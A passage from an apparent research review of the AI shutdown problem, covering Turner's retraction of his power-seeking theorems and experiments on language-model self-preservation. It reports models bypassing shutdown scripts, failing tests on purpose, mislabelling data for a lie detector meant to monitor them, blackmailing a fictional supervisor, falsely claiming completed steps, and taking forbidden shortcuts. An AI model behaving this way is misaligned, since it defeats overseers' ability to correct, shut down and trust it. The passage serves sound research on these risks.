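Krakovna and Kramar's n/(n + 1) result supports a third reply, that training leaves goals for new situations undetermined. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, argues against this reply with an example. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never encountered one. If AI systems likewise learn general features such as theft, their values in new states can't vary freely. The reply therefore works only if the new situation differs from training in the features the system learned. Shutdown could differ in this way, particularly if training includes few shutdown requests, but Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show that it does.

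### Turner's change of mind

Turner has become a sharp critic of his own theorems. In a note of 16 May 2023 on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he criticised the post's "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". He still thought then that the follow-up paper with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically, but by early 2024 he had rejected both. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," and cited the two papers as evidence. He said he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because he had believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward.

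In 2022 he argued against that belief on the basis of what reward does in the algorithms that train large networks. Reward controls how strongly each update makes the network repeat what it has just done. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to want to press it, because no update has strengthened a plan to do that. The robot may care about rubbish, bins, or something else that coincided with the reward.

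If Turner is right, we can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function, and rearranging the rewards is not the same as rearranging the goals that training could produce. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on language models. They are trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may think about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning may then strengthen those thoughts. He left it to experiments to determine whether this happens.

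Turner also disputes the step from counting to predicting, using an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using a small share of the possible problems. The network learned to add, although nearly all functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to the others, so someone counting functions would have expected it to fail on new problems. This shows that one can't predict the result of training by counting the functions that fit the data. Assuming a uniform choice among training-compatible goals is close to making that kind of prediction. But the example doesn't show which goal training will favour when a system first encounters an off switch.

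Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had raised a related objection in an earlier forum exchange. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation. Such a policy would be a cheat sheet with the right action for every state rather than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about systems that learn. He also pointed out that the goals agents learn may look nothing like reward functions, and that neural networks might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes.

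Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, and that people can see that dying is a poor plan for most goals without computing an optimal policy, so a capable agent can too. Turner later added a note saying that he had been "very wrong" to disagree with Ngo, who had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening had made his work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to the goals an agent uses in its own planning.

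The mathematics still holds, but it is uncertain how likely training is to produce such goals. Turner doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and worries in the 2024 memo about people who turn models into agents and give them large projects. When a commenter asked about training systems on outcomes for a very long time, until they pursue outcomes in general, Turner replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency", and agreed that such training might be a serious mistake.

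### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Several teams have looked for such behaviour in language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script and kept answering in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

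Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) used a similar set-up to find out why. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately, with 1,000 episodes per row.

| Instructions | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the problems | 100% |
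| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

This measure is strict, since even saving work before complying counts as a failure. When the model didn't comply in the second condition, it always wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. Two OpenAI models also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 episodes each. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does.

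One reader objected that finishing the task is the very reason instrumental convergence theory gives for avoiding shutdown. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that reason but don't remove it. A reply distinguished a narrow version, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation that comes from training. The results fit the narrow version. The last row also supports LeCun's remark that a robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

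These experiments therefore test one part of the theorems, whether an agent avoids shutdown when shutdown would defeat its goal. Every model had the same goal, so the experiments don't test whether most goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

### Does usefulness make the difference?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied whether a shortcut was useful. The study gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a budget that was too small. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown controls or acquiring resources, while others were ordinary rule-breaking. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus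 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

The conditions matter more here than the overall rate. The counts below, out of 210 runs each, follow from the published rates and differences.

| Shortcut | Official route | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden, useful | open | 4 |
| permitted, useful | open | 17 |
| permitted, useless | open | 1 |
| forbidden, useful | blocked | 37 |

The middle two rows differ only in whether the shortcut helped with the task, so its usefulness seems to affect what the models do. Telling the models that success was critical or that the stakes were existential made almost no difference. The mundane tasks also give the models less opportunity to role-play, and only 11 transcripts clearly mentioned a test. The record supported 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut for the sake of the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route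 first.

Of the language-model experiments, this experiment is the closest to the mechanism in the theorems, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that usefulness for one task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. A test of convergence would have to keep the environment fixed, give a model many goals that differ only in which end states it should prefer, and count how often the model keeps its options open.

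Reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds fit the models' assumptions better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives an example based on Cullen and colleagues' experiment. A game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. Ordinary agents often learn to press it, because they can then collect two coins instead of one. The incentive here works just as it does in an MDP. But the designers chose a reward that can only grow with time, and the example doesn't show how many other rewards would create the same incentive.

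### Whose survival?

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 142 scenarios where a simulated person asks the agent to decide something about its own future, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include agents that hesitate before complying and agents that hand the decision back to the person, which is often sensible. In about 18% of all episodes, the agent showed self-preservation and the step the person needed never happened.

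Four comparisons change who bears the cost of the same decision:

| What the agent does | When its own fate is at stake | In the comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels data used to train a lie detector | 21% (the detector will monitor this agent) | 7% (it will monitor someone else) |
| Fails a test on purpose | 24% (a high score leads to its deletion) | 5% (the score has no such consequence) |
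| Resists uninstalling itself | 10% (only the agent is lost) | 54% (a free clinic's only notes are lost too) |
| Resists a cost cut | 51% (the cut removes the agent) | 64% (the cut removes an ordinary tool) |

The first two rows suggest that some agents act differently when the outcome affects them. The last two suggest that much of what looks like self-preservation protects a task or people. Instrumental reasoning could produce both patterns, since an agent with a goal has reason to preserve a useful tool as well as itself.

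Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the rate at which self-preservation blocked the required step from 24% to 12%. A restricted agent keeps more options than a deleted one, so the theory would suggest a change in this direction. But a model playing a character from a story about threatened machines might react the same way, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' theorem as a reason to expect self-preservation, but they measured similar behaviour and did not vary the agent's goal as the theorem does.

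Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain most of these results, since telling agents that a scenario was an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Such awareness may matter more in other experiments. In one by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 discovered in fictional emails that a supervisor who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the events as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it called them a test.

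The scenarios also show why a model's refusal in conversation is weak evidence. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have completed a step.

Imitation remains a serious alternative to all explanations based on incentives. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models (2026)* describes models trained on short written answers in which an AI argues for its own continued operation. In one answer, to the question "Are you alive?", the AI says that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, each up to eight turns long. The version trained on rewritten answers of this kind showed the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation it argued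 clearly for staying on, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. It had learned to do so from examples, without any reward for surviving or any task that shutdown would have interrupted.
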